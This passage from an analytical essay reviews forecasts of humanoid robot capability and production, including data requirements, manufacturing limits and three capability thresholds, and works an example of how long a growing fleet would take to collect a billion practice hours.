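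Sales forecasts are even less informative about ability. The median Metaculus forecast was that Tesla's humanoids would go on sale to American consumers in May 2029, with a range from July 2027 to June 2033. Another Metaculus forecast, based on only 23 people's answers, was that 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks would be sold before 2031. Neither question depends on how the robots are trained, and people buy robots for many reasons. Most current buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026).

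The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its panel to compare several scenarios for 2030. In the slowest one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AI gaining all the abilities in that scenario by 2030 below one in a thousand. That estimate is too pessimistic for the robots alone. By February 2026, a humanoid from Figure had already loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, though it handled only larger dishes and had not been shown to work in other kitchens.

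Rodney Brooks expects much slower progress. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he predicts that robots in actual use will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He blames robot hands' lack of a sense of touch and doesn't assume that more practice will make up for it, so better hands could prove the forecast wrong.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Car companies promised driverless fleets years too early, but the roboticist Benjie Holson underestimated how fast robots would improve. In September 2025 he published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, from opening a door to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, Scientific American reported.

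But a robot only had to complete each challenge once. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's average success rate on these tasks was about 52%. For most of them, the company had collected less than nine hours of task-specific data. Holson was wrong about how soon a robot would turn a key in a lock, but a robot that fails about half the time is still far from threshold A, reliability at one prepared task.

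The AI Futures Project has graded the numerical predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts, but three months later METR's report moved them sharply.

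A forecast that one report can shift by a year or more is still useful, but its exact date is too uncertain to plan around. Brooks has retired the tables of dated predictions he began in 2018. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that many technologies have gone in directions nobody expected.

### Whether faster AI research shortens the physical path

Kokotajlo expects the need for large amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all AI research. Systems would then learn quickly from any kind of experience. A robot might need ten attempts to learn to handle a new connector, where today's robots need hundreds. Robots would still have to practice in the real world, but the practice would no longer be slow, and the shortage of robot data would matter much less.

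Erdil doubts that the feedback loop will go that far. To do so, better AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Erdil thinks there is a 10–20% chance that the loop will produce about ten years of progress in six months within the next three years.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs for language models from 2019 to 2026. They found that improvements in data explained more of the progress in pretraining than improvements in design did. Most of the data improvements came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. Patel infers that AI could automate this work.

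That inference is reasonable for language models but weaker for robots, because nobody can filter recordings that don't exist yet, and synthetic data is only as good as the simulator or model that produced it. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) likewise says the speed of future advances depends on high-quality training data, and on combining it with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

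Even if the software were perfect, manufacturers would still need time to build the robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with output doubling every six months. They don't expect that pace to last. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The current supply would be enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year.

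They then suppose that capable robots cause demand to jump at the end of 2027. Three years later, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If 3 million robots each worked 5,000 hours a year at human speed, they would do as much work as 7.5 million people working 2,000 hours each. At a third of human speed, the fast end of the range for many current robots, they would replace 2.5 million of the billions of people who do physical work.

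The estimate assumes that people run the factories and that robots don't help build more robots. Kokotajlo could fairly object that this leaves out what would speed up production. But someone or something has to build the first factories and install the machines, and robots can't help much until there are many of them.

Factories limit how quickly robots could take over most physical work, but threshold C doesn't require that much. A company could reach it with a few thousand machines if they did enough kinds of work cheaply enough. It would have to test them first, and even with faster research, it would need thousands of attempts without a failure to show that failures are rare. One forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. His example is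 driverless cars, which have to satisfy one regulator after another as they move from city to city. Brooks also thinks making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

Automated research should therefore bring B forward the most, because B depends heavily on how much a robot learns from each attempt. It would help less with the testing and manufacturing that come afterwards.

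### An illustration: collecting a billion hours

The following is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 robots that each practise for 5,000 hours a year, which gives 5 million hours in the first year. Suppose also that robots need a billion hours of experience before they can do most physical tasks. That is roughly Ken Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. If the fleet grows by a factor of g each year, the number of years required is about

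n = log(1 + (g − 1)H/h) / log g

where H is the number of hours needed and h is the number collected in the first year. With H at a billion and a fleet that doubles yearly, n is log 201 / log 2, or nearly eight years. The table gives the results for other assumptions:

| Hours needed | Fleet doubles yearly | Fleet quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 million | 4.4 years | 3.0 years |
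| 1 billion | 7.7 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 billion | 11.0 years | 6.3 years |

Better algorithms save the most time when robots are hard to add. Cutting the requirement from a billion hours to 100 million would shorten the wait by about three years for the fleet that doubles and by less than two for the one that quadruples. For a fleet that stayed at 1,000 robots, the wait would fall from 200 years to 20.

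Quadrupling every year is close to the pace of American tank production during the Second World War, which grew about 4.5-fold a year. Humanoid production has recently grown about as fast, but from almost nothing. To collect a billion hours this way, the company would need 256,000 robots by the fifth year. At $20,000 each, the price of 1X's home robot, they would cost about $5 billion. Current supplies of reducers could support a fleet of that size, so factories wouldn't be the main obstacle to collecting the data.

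The result depends mostly on how many hours of practice are needed, which nobody knows. In the 96-robot experiment, one task took about 660 hours of fleet practice. At that rate, ten thousand tasks would take 6.6 million hours, which the company could collect in little more than a year. Experts would also have to spend about 300,000 hours steering the robots beforehand, or 150 years of full-time work for one person. If learning each task made the next one easier, the total could be far lower. But if ten thousand tasks covered only a small part of what workers do, or if each workplace needed its own practice, even a billion hours might not be enough. The calculation also treats every hour as equally useful, although practicing the same task endlessly would become less useful.

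### Dates for the three thresholds

None of these forecasters uses thresholds A, B and C, so matching their dates to them takes some judgement. The evidence on what robots can do now is clearer. Rivière and Denain, drawing on interviews with roboticists, report that robots pick varied items in warehouses with over 99% reliability. Robots from the company DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% were good enough. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors at human speed with 99% reliability. These are prepared tasks, and a factory might still reject a machine that fails once in a hundred attempts.

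Robots perform much worse when tasks and places vary. Physical Intelligence's robots have tidied bedrooms in homes they hadn't trained in, but often needed more than one try. As of February 2026, no robot had assembled a piece of flat-pack furniture by itself. Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed about 88% of household tasks, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects, places and tasks.

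| Threshold | Present evidence | Main bottleneck | Published dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reliable at one prepared task | Reached for warehouse picking and close for towels and some connectors; not reached for most assembly | Rare failures and precise contact | Already reached for simple jobs; laundry folding at roughly human speed in 2027 (Erdil); dexterity far below human hands beyond 2036 (Brooks) |
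| B: learns new tasks in unfamiliar places with little help | Some folding and tidying in new homes; new tasks usually need demonstrations or an expert | Transfer, and practice without people | No direct forecast; before 2030, 74% for a cheap robot that learns from video (Metaculus) and 49% for a reliable household robot (prediction market) |
| C: broad range of work at a competitive cost | No robot comes close; many are 3–10 times slower than people | Reliability across many tasks, then the cost of supervision and machines | No direct forecast; by 2030 if "every field" includes physical work (Patel); median of 2040 for full automation (Erdil) |
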